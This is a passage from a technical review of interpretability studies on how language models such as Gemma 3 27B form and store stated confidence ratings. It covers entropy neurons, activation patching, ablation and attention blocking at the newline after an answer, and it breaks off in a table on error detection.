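where the covariance uses the current probabilities of the ratings. Shrinking the logits lowers the average only if higher ratings tend to have higher logits. If it continues until all three ratings are equally likely, the average approaches 70 from either side. A flatter distribution therefore makes the rating noisier, but it doesn't mean that the model rates the answer as less likely to be right.

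Pure rescaling also cannot explain why instruction-tuned models so often give near-maximum ratings. In those cases the highest ratings usually have the highest logits. Multiplying every logit by the same positive number cannot raise the logit for 60 above the logit for 99, so something else must determine their order.

Real entropy neurons do more than rescale the logits. In Pythia and Gemma 2B, most of their effect reaches the logits directly, where it could favour some ratings over others. If two ratings are nearly tied, a small direct effect is enough to change which one the model writes. For example, if 90 has a logit of 3.0 and 80 has 2.9, a direct contribution that favours 80 by 0.2 lowers the written rating from 90 to 80.

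Such near-ties may be more common among ratings than among answers, because ratings such as 80 and 90 mean nearly the same thing, unlike answers such as "form" and "burrow". This matters for Gemma 3 27B, the main model Kumaran and colleagues studied, if its entropy neurons resemble those of the much smaller Gemma 2B, which is still unclear.

### Why a logit difference can mislead

The last row of the table shows a problem for experiments on stated confidence. Researchers often measure an intervention by its effect on a difference between logits, because this responds to changes too small to alter the written rating. Kumaran and colleagues take the logit of the original confidence class minus the mean logit of the other classes:

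$$D = z_{y^*} - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k \neq y^*} z_k$$

Here $y^*$ is the original class and $K$ is the number of classes. Adding a constant $c$ to every logit leaves $D$ the same, because $c$ cancels. Multiplying every logit by $s$ turns $D$ into $sD$. In the example, $D$ falls 20%, from 3.0 to 2.4, but the greedy rating remains 90.

The same holds for any weighted sum of logits whose weights add up to zero. One such measure is the gap between the average logits of high and low ratings, which Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) used in *Wired for Overconfidence* to look for components that inflate stated confidence. They write that the subtraction "neutralizes global shifts in activation magnitude". It does cancel a constant added to all the logits, but a change in the normalization scale multiplies the logits, and so multiplies the gap by the same factor.

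An intervention can therefore seem to reduce stated confidence when it has only flattened the distribution of ratings. Intervening on any component that changes the length of the residual vector can have this effect, and the risk is greatest near the end of the network, where entropy neurons act.

This problem largely doesn't affect Kumaran and colleagues' conclusions, because they also report how often the rating's first token changes and, in most experiments, how far the written confidence moves. Gemma uses RMSNorm, so rescaling the final vector cannot change which token ranks first. Rescaling also cannot explain why the written rating rises after some interventions and falls after others. For their mean ablations, they report only the logit difference and the first-token change rate, and the change rate is the safer evidence.

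A study that must use logit differences could control for scaling by repeating the intervention with the normalization divisor held at its original value, as Stolfo and colleagues did for the loss. It could also divide $D$ by the standard deviation of the rating logits, since scaling changes both by the same factor.

### Entropy neurons before and after post-training

If entropy neurons strongly influenced how confident assistants sound, we might expect post-training to change them. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* compared the ten neurons that best fit the weight criteria in each base model with the ten in its post-trained versions. Some versions had gone through full post-training, and others only through supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example responses.

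| Base model | Post-trained version | Shared neurons, of 10 | Average change in weight ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Full | 8 | 0.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fine-tuning only | 10 | 0.1% |
| Mistral-7B | Full | 9 | 0.03% |
| Mistral-7B | Fine-tuning only | 8 | 0.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | Full | 9 | 1.9% |

The weight ratio is a neuron's weight norm divided by the absolute value of the logarithm of its LogitVar. The last column gives the shared neurons' average change in this ratio, as a percentage of the mean ratio for all the entropy neurons in the study. The study concludes that entropy neurons cannot explain the differences in confidence between base and post-trained models.

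The overlap is far larger than chance would produce, because the last layer of each model has more than 10,000 neurons, and even within the quarter with the largest weights, two random sets of ten would rarely share a neuron. But post-training usually changes weights only slightly, so almost any rule that selects neurons by their weights might give a similar overlap. The study does not compare entropy neurons with other kinds. The rule also selects exactly ten neurons in every model, so the comparison cannot be used to tell whether post-training creates or removes entropy neurons.

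Similar output weights also don't show whether post-training changes how strongly the neurons activate. Even a firmer result would apply only to output confidence, because the study defines confidence as the probability of the token the model produces and did not ask any model to rate its confidence. Its conclusion is therefore compatible with any account of stated confidence.

### The missing ablation

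No published experiment seems to have ablated entropy neurons on their own and recorded the confidence ratings the model then wrote. Studies that ablate these neurons have measured the loss, the output entropy or the source of the answer. Studies that changed confidence ratings intervened on whole residual vectors, attention heads or MLP layers.

Zhao and colleagues came closest to a direct test. They had models answer factual questions and then rate each answer from 0 to 99. For the wrong answers, they ranked attention heads and whole MLP layers by how much each contributed to the gap between high and low ratings at the rating position.

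The last-layer MLP was among the top ten components every time. In Qwen2.5-3B it ranked first or second on all three question sets, and in Qwen2.5-7B it ranked first on both sets tested. In Llama-3.2-3B it ranked third, fifth and ninth. Zhao and colleagues then replaced its output at the rating position with its output from a run whose prompt contained the correct answer. In both 3B models, this reduced the gap more than doing the same for all but one of the other components.

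So the last layer affects the logits of the ratings. But entropy neurons are a tiny fraction of the thousands of neurons in a last-layer MLP. Ordinary neurons that directly promote the tokens for high ratings could produce the whole effect. Entropy neurons could also contribute by changing the scale, and the gap does not show how much of the effect comes from each kind of neuron.

Zhao and colleagues did record written ratings, and these became better calibrated after their interventions, but they changed ten components at once. In Qwen2.5-3B on PopQA, a set of questions about facts of varying obscurity, the ten were nine whole MLP layers and one attention head. Replacing all ten reduced the gap by about 8.5, from about 10. Scaling alone could do that only if the final residual vector became more than six times as long, which is hard to believe. Most of the reduction probably comes from components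 that raise or lower particular ratings.

A fairly simple direct test would be to mean-ablate the entropy neurons at the rating position only, then record the greedy rating and the probability of every possible rating. Researchers could repeat this with the normalization divisor held fixed, and could also ablate other last-layer neurons that add vectors of similar length for comparison. If entropy neurons only rescale the logits, in a model with RMSNorm the greedy ratings should stay the same, and for each prompt all the differences between rating logits should change by the same factor. If high ratings became less likely relative to low ones even with the divisor fixed, the neurons would be affecting stated confidence directly.

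## Where stated confidence is stored between answer and rating

An answer can affect the rating that follows it only through information that attention carries forward before the last layer. Kumaran and colleagues compared two hypotheses about when the model turns that information into a confidence estimate and where it stores the result.

Under the *just-in-time* hypothesis, the model doesn't compute its confidence until it is prompted for a rating. It then gathers features of the question and answer at the rating position and computes the rating from them. Under the *cached retrieval* hypothesis, the model evaluates the answer as soon as it is complete, stores the result just after the answer, and later copies that result to the rating position.

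These hypotheses concern timing, so each is compatible with both the first-order and the second-order account. A model could store a plain readout of its token probabilities early, or it could evaluate its answer separately only when asked for a rating.

### The prompt as a sequence of positions

The main rating prompt has the following order.

| Position | Text | Can it depend on the request for a rating? |
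|---|---|---|
| Opening | A sentence announcing a question and the model's earlier answer | No |
| Question | "What is the name for a hare's nest?" | No |
| Answer | "form" | No |
| Answer-end position | A newline | No |
| Control position | The next token, where the request begins | Only on its first token |
| Instructions | Ten confidence classes and the output format | Yes |
| Rating position | The colon after the final "Confidence" | Yes |

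The last column follows from the way attention works. Each head computes a score $S_{rc}$ for how relevant position $c$ is to position $r$, and turns the scores into weights:

$$A = \text{softmax}(S + M)$$

The mask $M$ is zero for allowed connections and $-\infty$ for forbidden ones, which get a weight of zero. Language models forbid every connection to a later position, so the vector at the newline is the same whether a request for a rating, a request for a translation or nothing follows it. If that vector contains a confidence, the model computed it without using any information from the request.

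The opening sentence weakens this a little, because showing a model its own earlier answer is a hint that some kind of evaluation will follow, even if the prompt does not mention confidence.

The experiments also observe the model reading its answer back rather than writing it. Kumaran and colleagues point out that a transformer computes the same vectors for a text whether it generates the text or reads it. That is true only if the preceding text is the same, and here it differed because the prompt that first produced the answers began with the confidence instructions.

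### Why a model might evaluate an answer before the request

A model trained to predict the next token can also compute information that it doesn't need until later. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, describe two ways this can happen. The first is *pre-caching*. Attention connects positions, so errors at later tokens also adjust the computations at earlier ones, and a model can learn to prepare information in advance. The second is *breadcrumbs*, where the features that help with the next token may also turn out to be useful later.

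To separate the two, they trained models without the learning signal that errors at later positions send back to earlier ones. On an artificial task that required values from ten earlier positions, a normally trained transformer learned to compute those values in advance, while one trained without the signal did little better than always answering zero. On ordinary text, the signal mattered much less for small models such as GPT-2. That result favours the breadcrumbs explanation for small models, but the signal mattered more as model size increased.

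Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, describe a third source. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a computation learned because it helps at one position also runs at positions where it doesn't help.

Any of these could produce an early evaluation of an answer. A quiz transcript, for example, continues with "Correct" after a right answer and with a correction after a wrong one, so evaluating the answer at the newline would help predict the next word. Neither study looked at confidence, but together they make cached retrieval less surprising, since the model wouldn't need to anticipate the request for a rating.

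### Steering

To find directions that separate high from low confidence, Kumaran and colleagues took 25 answers that Gemma 3 27B had rated "Almost certain" and 25 it had rated "No chance". All fifty answers were correct, so the two groups did not differ in accuracy. For each layer and position, they subtracted the low group's average residual vector from the high group's to get a high-confidence vector, and reversed its sign to get a low-confidence one. They scaled both vectors to 3% of the length of the residual vector at that layer, then multiplied them by 2 or 5. They added one or the other while the model processed 200 other questions, half with high ratings and half with low ones.

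At the answer-end position, the high vector raised the ratings and the low vector lowered them, most strongly at layers 21 to 25 of 62. At the rating position, the effect peaked at layers 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at an earlier colon in the instructions, or even at the token right after the newline, which is the answer-end position's immediate neighbour. Steering at the last token of the answer did change the ratings, but the researchers set that position aside because it holds the content of the answer as well as any evaluation of it.

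Steering at the newline shows that this position holds something the rating depends on, which could be a finished evaluation or information used to compute one. Kumaran and colleagues argue that steering there should fail if the model computes confidence just in time. This is too strong, because the newline's vector could record only that the subject is obscure, and the model could use this later, at the rating position, to work out a rating. Obscure subjects presumably get lower ratings, so the steering vector would contain that feature too, and adding it would shift the rating even though the model had not yet computed any confidence.

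Kumaran and colleagues also checked whether their interventions produced unnatural vectors. At strength 2, the steered vectors were about as similar to the originals as vectors from different questions are to each other, with cosines of around 0.999. At strength 5, the cosines at the answer-end position were 0.992 and 0.994, below the range of 0.998 to 1.000 that covers the middle 90% of natural pairs. Only the shifts at strength 2, which also changed the ratings, were therefore within natural variation, although the researchers describe all the shifts that way. Shifts at the control position were about as large but had no effect, so general disruption is an unlikely explanation for the changed ratings.

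### Restoring confidence after corrupting the answer

The patching experiment starts by destroying the model's information about its answer. For 200 questions with high ratings, the researchers replaced the embedding of each answer token (the vector with which it enters the first layer) with an average over 100 other prompts. The ratings dropped to the lowest class, and the first token of the rating changed every time. They then ran the corrupted prompt again and restored the original residual vector at a single position and layer. For a measure such as the average rating, recovery is

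$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{corrupt}}}{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{corrupt}}} \times 100\%$$

Restoring the answer-end position recovered at most 24.3% of the lost confidence, at layer 25. Restoring the control position recovered −1.4%. Restoring the rating position recovered almost all of the lost confidence, but only after about layer 30.

If ratings fell from 0.95 to 0.05, a 24.3% recovery would raise the average to 0.27. The average does not show whether all the ratings rose a little or about a quarter of them returned to "Almost certain".

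The near-complete recovery at the rating position is almost guaranteed. The logits for the rating depend only on the final residual vector there, so restoring that vector after the last layer must restore the original rating, whatever mechanism produced it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), who developed this corrupt-and-restore method in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, call strong effects at the last token in late layers "unsurprising". Heimersheim and Nanda explain more generally that a restored activation already includes the effects of all the intact components before it. The layer at which recovery rises is more informative. Recovery at the rating position is low until about layer 30, so most of the information needed for the rating arrives there around then.

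The architecture also means that any effect at the answer-end position must rise and fall between the first and last layers. Before the first layer, the newline has the same vector in the intact and the corrupted prompt, so restoring it changes nothing. Restoring it after the last layer also changes nothing, because no other position can read it.

The earlier peak must also come before the rating position has received all its information. This holds under either hypothesis, since information always reaches the rating position from earlier layers. Kumaran and colleagues treat the order of the two peaks as support for cached retrieval, but it is weaker evidence than the contrast between neighbouring tokens, because the control position is subject to the same constraints and recovers nothing.

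Several things could explain why recovery at the answer-end position is only partial. Other positions may store part of the confidence. The restored vector may also lose influence in later layers, because the newline can attend to the corrupted answer again after layer 25. Finally, the corrupted answer may act as evidence against a high rating. With the answer corrupted, the model chose "No chance" rather than a neutral rating, as if the answer were plainly wrong, and every other position after the answer still carried that effect.

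Partial recovery is common in such experiments. When Meng and colleagues corrupted the subject of a factual statement in GPT-2 XL, the probability of the correct completion fell by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one vector at the last token of the subject recovered 8.7 points, just under half of the loss. Kumaran and colleagues conclude from their result that cached retrieval may be one of several overlapping mechanisms.

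### Ablation and swaps

Patching showed that activations at the answer-end position can partly restore a rating. To test whether the model needs this position, the researchers mean-ablated one position at a time on 400 prompts, replacing its activations with their average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence prompts. Ablation partly disrupted the ratings at the answer-end position, most strongly at layer 25, and at the rating position after layer 30. It had no effect at the control position.

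They warn that the average of high-confidence and low-confidence vectors does not represent medium confidence, just as the average of the vectors for "brilliant" and "terrible" does not mean "mediocre". The ablation removes only the information specific to the prompt. It does this at a single layer, so the newline could partly rebuild that information by attending to the answer again.

The swap experiment tests whether the stored information concerns confidence or only the content of the answer. The researchers took the residual vector at the answer-end position of a donor prompt and inserted it into a recipient prompt. They used 400 recipients with high ratings and 400 with low ratings, and gave each one high-rated and one low-rated donor. Only 221 low-confidence prompts were available, so some appeared more than once. Any foreign vector may disturb the model, so swaps between prompts with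 similar ratings measure this general disturbance.

Inserting a low-confidence vector into a high-confidence prompt reduced the rating, and the reverse swap raised it. Both shifts were larger than the changes from same-confidence swaps and peaked at layer 26. The same pattern appeared in later layers at the rating position but not at the control position.

This is the best evidence that the answer-end position carries something general about confidence. If its vector held only the identity of the answer, a vector from a question about French rivers should not move the rating for a question about a hare's nest towards the donor's own rating. But the researchers matched donors and recipients on length, not difficulty, so the swap might transfer "this question is hard" instead of "this answer is probably wrong". Swaps between two prompts with the same question and different answers, such as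 "form" and "burrow", would distinguish the two.

### Cutting the paths between positions

None of these experiments shows how the information travels. To trace it, Kumaran and colleagues used attention blocking, a method from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023). The method extends the mask $M$ by setting $M_{rc}$ to $-\infty$ for a chosen pair of positions, so that position $r$ can no longer attend to position $c$.

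Geva and colleagues used it to study how GPT-2 and GPT-J complete statements such as "Beats Music is owned by". The early layers gather many facts about the company at the last token of its name, and attention heads in later layers extract the one needed to complete the sentence. Blocking the final position's attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Cached retrieval of confidence would work similarly, with the newline storing the confidence as the last token of the company's name stores the facts.

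The first tests used the long prompt with the ten confidence classes. Blocking attention from the rating position to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than blocking attention to the control position. So the rating position does not need to attend directly to the question or answer. But blocking its attention to the answer-end position had no effect either, although a simple version of cached retrieval predicts that it would.

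The researchers then wrote a much shorter prompt for a single-digit rating from 0 to 9, with only a few tokens between the newline and the rating position. They blocked attention in windows of 12 consecutive layers on 500 questions. Blocking the direct path from the end of the answer to the rating position now changed about 21% of ratings, with the peak at layers 30 to 36. Blocking the newline's attention to the answer changed about 20%, with the peak at layers 22 to 28. Gemma thus appears to collect information from the answer at the newline first and pass it to the rating position six to eight layers later.

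| Prompt | Blocked connection | Ratings changed |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Rating position reads control position | About 10% |
| Both | Rating position reads question and answer | About 10% |
| Short | Rating position reads answer-end position | About 21% |
| Short | Answer-end position reads answer | About 20% |
| Long | Rating position reads answer-end position | No effect |
| Long | All later positions read answer-end position | 20% |
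| Long | All later positions read last answer token | 50% |
| Long | The same, but answer-end position may still read it | 20% |
| Long | All later positions read any answer token | 70% |
| Long | The same, but answer-end position may still read them | 40% |

Cutting the direct path changes 21% of the ratings, which is a modest effect. Cutting a connection to an apparently irrelevant token changes about 10%, perhaps because many ratings are near-ties, so the direct path accounts for about 11 extra percentage points. A changed rating may also differ from the original by only one digit.

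### Indirect routes

Kumaran and colleagues attribute the null result in the long prompt to indirect routes. More than a hundred instruction tokens lie between the newline and the rating position. Information can move from the newline to any of these tokens in one layer and on to the rating position in a later one, so cutting the direct connection leaves many other routes open.

Their own results support this. Preventing *all* later positions from reading the newline changed 20% of ratings in the long prompt, but preventing only the rating position from reading it changed nothing. Some of the tokens in between must therefore carry information from the newline. Steering or ablating the control position had no effect, which also fits if the information is spread so thinly over the instructions that no single token matters.

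Studies of models that take images as well as text have also found that information travels along indirect paths. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026), blocking the direct path from the image to the last token of the prompt had almost no effect on accuracy in Qwen3-VL-4B, but disrupting the path through the text tokens caused large drops.

*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) blocked the two routes from a crucial earlier token to the last token, first separately and then together. The model kept its answer in 99.7% of cases when only the last token could not read the earlier one, and in 90.6% when only the tokens in between could not. When no later token could read it, the model kept its answer in 25.3% of cases. Either route alone was nearly enough to preserve the answer, so blocking only one revealed very little.

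Kumaran and colleagues did not report the middle condition, in which the instruction tokens cannot attend to the newline but the rating position can. They acknowledge that they have not established the exact route in long prompts or identified the attention heads that carry the information. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend path patching for such cases. This method changes a component's output only in the input to one chosen later component, which separates direct effects from relayed ones.

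The indirect routes also weaken the case against just-in-time computation. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that blocking rules it out, because the rating position does not attend to the question or the answer. But the instruction tokens come after the start of the request, and they can attend to the answer as well. The model could compute a confidence at those tokens and pass it to the rating position, which would still be computation on request, though not at the last token.

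The last row of the table suggests that something like this does happen. When the newline was the only later position that could read the answer, 40% of ratings still changed, compared with 10% for the control. So in the long prompt, some information about the answer reaches the rating without passing through the newline. The short prompt leaves less room for a computation on request, but still has a few tokens between the newline and the rating position.

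In the table, letting the newline read the last answer token reduced the share of changed ratings from 50% to 20%. The newline can therefore supply much of what later positions would otherwise take directly from that token, and this is often sufficient for the rating. But cutting the newline off from all later positions changed only 20% of ratings, so it is seldom necessary.

### Other prompts, datasets and models

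Kumaran and colleagues repeated the steering, patching, ablation and swap experiments on Gemma with a prompt that asks for an integer from 0 to 100, and on Qwen 2.5 7B with the ten classes. In both cases, interventions at the answer-end position affected the rating, while those at the control position did not, and effects at the rating position appeared in later layers. Steering was weaker in Qwen. Qwen also used a narrower range of ratings, so the researchers had to contrast "Likely" with "Unlikely" instead of the two extremes.

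Patching, ablation and swaps gave the same general pattern in Gemma on BigMath, a set of maths problems, and on MMLU. Gemma solved 40.2% of the BigMath problems and answered 76.8% of the MMLU questions correctly. On MMLU, the swaps worked mainly from low confidence to high. The researchers suggest this is because Gemma gave mostly high ratings on that test.

The hardest test was Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters and 40 layers. The rating prompt included the whole chain of reasoning that the model wrote before its answer, so in the patching experiment the researchers corrupted the question, reasoning and answer together. Restoring the newline after the answer again recovered a substantial part of the confidence, but restoring the next token did not. Swaps also worked, mostly from low to high, unsurprisingly for a model that rated about 92% of its answers "Almost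 certain".

Mean ablation gave a different result. In Magistral, ablating the newline disrupted the ratings no more than ablating the control position did. Kumaran and colleagues explain this by redundancy, since the rating position could get the information directly from the reasoning when the newline was ablated. A linear probe could predict the later rating from many points in the reasoning. It did better towards the end, where it performed about as well as at the newline.

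This explanation is plausible, but the probe results are only correlations. Ablating the newline together with the end of the reasoning would be a better test. Unlike Gemma's short answers, Magistral's reasoning may also contain explicit doubts, such as "I'm not sure", which the model could use when it chooses a rating. There is good evidence that the newline *can* drive Magistral's rating, but none that the model depends on it.

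All these replications kept the wording of each prompt fixed. Kumaran and colleagues mention instructions to respond "confidently" or "uncertainly" as an obvious next step, since these might change the stored signal or only how the model expresses it. The same question applies to the expert and non-expert prompts of Huang and colleagues. The published blocking results also come only from Gemma 3 27B, so there is less evidence across models for the route from answer to newline to rating than for the role of the newline.

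### How much the newline holds alone

A later study by an overlapping team provides the joint ablation that is missing for ratings, but for a related task. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, showed Gemma 3 27B its own answers and asked whether they were correct, with "Y" or "N" as the only options. They measured how well it told right answers from wrong ones with $d'$, which comes from signal detection theory:

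$$d' = z(\text{share of right answers accepted}) - z(\text{share of wrong answers accepted})$$

Here $z$ converts a share into the corresponding point on a standard normal distribution. A $d'$ of zero means the model accepts right and wrong answers equally often.

Corrupting the answer tokens reduced $d'$, a measure of how well the model detects its own errors, from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the newline at layer 30 raised it to 0.89, recovering about 74% of the loss, which shows that the newline can support most of this ability. Restoring the last answer token at layer 15 recovered all of it. The 74% is not directly comparable with the 24.3% for ratings, because the two experiments measured different things.

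Ablating the newline alone had no detectable effect at any layer. Ablating the last answer token alone did great damage up to the middle layers, but the damage faded by layer 30, presumably because other positions already held the necessary information. Ablating both did more damage than ablating either alone. At layer 27, $d'$ was 0.82 with only the last answer token ablated and 0.31 with both ablated.

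| Ablated at layer 27 | $d'$ |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.20 |
| Newline | Within 0.07 of the value above |
| Last answer token | 0.82 |
| Both | 0.31 |

This pattern is consistent with two positions holding overlapping copies of the same information. The newline matters, but its contribution is visible only when the other copy is gone. A null result from ablating a single position, as in Magistral, is therefore weak evidence that the position is unimportant. If ratings work the same way, the model stores its confidence around the end of the answer, and the newline is just the place where researchers can study it without also changing the answer.

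Transformers also store other kinds of information at punctuation. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) gave Pythia 2.8B short stories in which one character loves parties and another hates them, then asked how one of the characters would feel. The researchers kept the attention pattern fixed and replaced the information at the commas after the two statements with information from a story with the opposite preferences. This reduced the logit difference between the possible answers by 37%. Replacing only the words of the statements reduced it by 38%, and replacing both reduced it by 75%. The model therefore relied on the commas about as much as on the words that expressed the preferences.

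Replacing the information at the full stop had 0.29 times the effect of replacing the words before it when no irrelevant text followed each statement, and 1.15 times the effect when 22 irrelevant tokens did. If confidence behaves like sentiment, models should rely more on the newline and less on the answer itself when the request for a rating comes long after the answer. Kumaran and colleagues' two prompts cannot test this, because they differ in wording and rating scale as well as in length.

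## Whether the stored signal is more than token probability

The vector at the newline after an answer might only summarize how probable the answer's tokens were (the first-order account of confidence), or it might contain a new evaluation of the answer (the second-order account).

To write the two accounts as formulas, let $r$ be the rating, $X_{\text{act}}$ the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens (the logarithms of their probabilities) and $X_{\text{eval}}$ a signal that comes from comparing the finished answer with the question:

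$$\text{first-order: } r = f(X_{\text{act}}) + \text{noise} \qquad \text{second-order: } r = g(X_{\text{act}}, X_{\text{eval}}) + \text{noise}$$

In their study of error detection, Kumaran and colleagues compare the two signals to recall and recognition in human memory. Someone who can't recall the word for a hare's nest may still recognize that "burrow" is wrong.

If the first-order account is right, nothing else about an answer should help predict its rating once the token probabilities are known, and changing the state that produced the answer should change the rating. If the second-order account is right, answers with the same token probability can get different ratings, and wrong answers should tend to get lower ratings than correct ones.

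Kumaran and colleagues also argue that a first-order system cannot detect its own errors, because greedy decoding always picks the most probable option. This is true when there are only two options, since the chosen one then has at least half of the probability, but not when the question is open. A model might answer "burrow" with a probability of 0.3 because no other answer has more than 0.2, and that probability alone implies that the answer is probably wrong. Error detection is therefore evidence for a second signal only if the model can distinguish correct from incorrect answers that have similar probabilities.

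### How much of a rating token probability explains

Kumaran and colleagues tested how well six summaries of the answer's log-probabilities predict Gemma 3 27B's ratings. They used ridge regression, a linear regression that penalizes large weights, and measured $R^2$, the share of the variance in ratings that the regression explains on questions it was not fitted to.

| Summary of the answer's token log-probabilities | Variance in ratings explained |
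|---|---|
| Lowest | 10.1% |
| Mean | 8.4% |
| First token | 7.0% |
| Variance across tokens | 5.1% |
| Last token | 3.9% |
| Highest | 2.5% |
| All six together | 10.0% |

Combining the six measures gives no improvement over the best one, so they carry much the same information, partly because the answers are short. For a one-token answer, the lowest, mean, first, last and highest values are identical, and the variance is zero.

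The researchers then added the activations at the newline to the regression. The variance that only the activations explain is

$$R^2_{\text{unique}} = \max\bigl(0,\; R^2_{\text{both}} - R^2_{\text{log-prob}}\bigr),$$

which peaked at 38% around layer 40. Together, the activations and the log-probabilities explained about 48%.

The 38% is probably an underestimate. In another analysis in the same study, the newline activations alone explained about 75% of the variance. The regression has 5,376 inputs, one for each dimension of the residual stream, but is fit on only about 2,400 questions at a time, so the result depends heavily on the size of the regularization penalty. The 38% comes from a fixed, light penalty, while the analysis that gave 75% used a tuned one.

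The comparison favours the activations, so the gap between 10% and 38% is weaker evidence against a first-order account than it looks. The activations come from the same run as the rating, and under greedy decoding the rating is a fixed function of what the model computes in that run. The log-probabilities come from an earlier run, in which Gemma wrote the answer and also rated it. The ratings from the two runs correlated at only 0.63, so either set explains about 40% of the variance in the other.

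The change of run cannot be the main reason for the low figure, because the mean log-probability explained even less of the ratings from its own run (4.9%). But the study did not test the probability Gemma assigns to the answer's tokens when they appear in the rating prompt. The choice of measure could matter, because Kim and Kang found that whether stated confidence or token probability looks better can depend on how a study measures them, even for the same answers.

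Linear regression can also miss a nonlinear relationship. Suppose five answers have log-probabilities of −0.01, −0.05, −0.5, −1 and −6, and a model rates the first two at 0.95 and the other three at 0.55. The log-probability completely determines the rating, yet the best straight line explains only 28% of the variance in the ratings. Ratings on a ten-point scale that cluster near the top could easily follow this pattern. A regression that allows curves and steps would be a fairer test.

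The six summaries also leave out other measures of output confidence, such as the entropy at the first answer token, the gap in probability between the top two answers and the agreement among sampled answers. The omission of semantic entropy is important because a model can be confident about each token and still uncertain about the meaning of its answer, as *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) points out.

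The choice of measure can even change the sign of the result. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the stated confidence of Qwen2.5-14B with two internal measures on classification tasks. Confidence based on token probabilities correlated positively with stated confidence in 15 of 16 combinations of task and prompt. The correlation with low entropy over the answer options was generally weaker and often negative. In this setting, a study that used only entropy would have overstated the difference between stated confidence and output confidence.

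Even if the probability measures were perfect, the remaining variance might not reflect a judgement of the answer's quality, because the probe predicts the *rating*, which can vary for reasons unrelated to whether the answer is right. For example, if Gemma tended to write "Highly likely" after answers about geography and "Likely" after answers about sport, a probe that detected the topic would explain some of the variance even if Gemma had not evaluated its answers. The 38% therefore shows only that ratings depend on more than these six summaries.

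### Interventions just before the answer

Kumaran and colleagues' other argument against a first-order account is that interventions at the colon before the answer do not change the rating, even though the model picks the first answer token there. A probe at the colon could still predict some of the rating, but with an $R^2$ of about 0.2, compared with 0.75 at the newline.

This makes it unlikely that the rating depends directly on the signal at the colon that determined the answer. But the model could recompute much the same quantity later. At the newline, it can attend to both "hare's nest" and "form" and estimate how strongly the question suggests the answer, which might come close to the original token probability. The rating would then still contain first-order information. Also, in an answer of several tokens, only the first token's probability comes from the colon. The others come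 from positions within the answer, which the colon experiment did not change.

Activations contain more information about confidence before the answer when the prompt lists the options. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave Gemma multiple-choice questions and asked for its confidence ratings in a separate run. Activations at the colon before the answer explained 39% of the variance in these ratings and 58% of the variance in calibrated token probability, which is the probability of the chosen option after temperature scaling to better match accuracy. Calibrated token probability could not explain 27 of the 39 percentage points. At the last token of the question, before the options, activations explained almost none of the variance in either the ratings or calibrated token probability.

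Some of what determines a rating may be present before the model picks an option, presumably because the model can already compare the options with the question. A probe can find information that the model never uses for its rating, so this does not contradict the null result. The study steered at this colon but recorded whether the model answered, not how it rated the answer.

### Shared circuits for recall and uncertainty

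*SCIURus* (Teplica, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that a model's uncertainty largely arises in the same parts of the network as its factual answers, which seems to favour a first-order account. The study tested eight models with 2 to 13 billion parameters on five datasets that mostly require recall of facts.

The researchers sampled 32 answers to each question and trained a probe to predict the share that would be correct, instead of asking the models for ratings. The probe's input was the last layer's activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written an answer. They treated the probe's output $p$ as the model's confidence.

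In one experiment they erased the embeddings of key words in the question, such as the name of its subject, then restored the original activations at one location $\ell$ at a time. They recorded $p$ and also $m$, the probability of the correct first token. If recall and uncertainty use the same circuits, a restoration that brings back half of the lost $m$ should also bring back half of the lost $p$:

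$$\frac{m_{\text{restored}(\ell)} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}} \approx \frac{p_{\text{restored}(\ell)} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

The probe's confidence and the probability of the correct answer largely responded to the same restorations. Zeroing the outputs of attention and MLP layers led to the same conclusion. There were exceptions when the answer appeared in the question. For example, when the question was who owns Google Street View, restoring the token "Google" raised the probe's confidence but lowered the probability of the correct answer, "Google".

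Teplica and colleagues conclude that a model's confidence may come mainly from its question-answering process rather than from separate reasoning about uncertainty. But the result is also compatible with a second-order account of *ratings*. A model has to retrieve what it knows about hares to judge whether "burrow" is right, so damage to its factual memory should impair both answering and evaluation. Interventions on whole layers also cannot distinguish two computations that share a layer.

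The probe is applied before the model has produced an answer, so it estimates whether the model will get the question right and does not evaluate a particular answer. In the restoration experiment, the researchers also excluded questions on which the model was confidently wrong, because there was almost no probability on the correct answer to restore. This was reasonable for their purpose, but the two accounts differ most on these questions.

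### Judging a text or judging oneself

The rating experiment by Kumaran and colleagues doesn't require the model to have any access to its own earlier state, although they describe stated confidence as self-evaluation. They pasted the answer into the prompt, and the activations at the newline depend only on the preceding text and the model's weights. If another model had written "form" and the researchers had pasted that into the same prompt, Gemma would have computed the same vector and written the same rating. Gemma could therefore be judging the answer from what it knows about hares, without any information about how the answer was produced.

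This objection doesn't prove that models lack access to their own state. When a model rereads an answer in its original context, it recreates the activations it had when writing the answer, and later positions could use them in a rating. But the null result at the colon suggests that Gemma makes little use of them. The evidence therefore fits a judgement of the question and answer better than monitoring of how the model produced the answer.

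The error-detection study compared how well Gemma judged its own answers and answers written by GPT-4o. For each of 1,929 trivia questions, GPT-4o wrote three wrong answers: a plausible one, a clearly wrong one on the same topic, and one from an unrelated field. Gemma had to judge whether each of these answers, and its own, was correct. The prompt called each one "the candidate's answer". As before, a higher $d'$ means that Gemma told right answers from wrong ones better.

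| Source of the wrong answer | Wrong answers accepted | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 59% | 1.78 |
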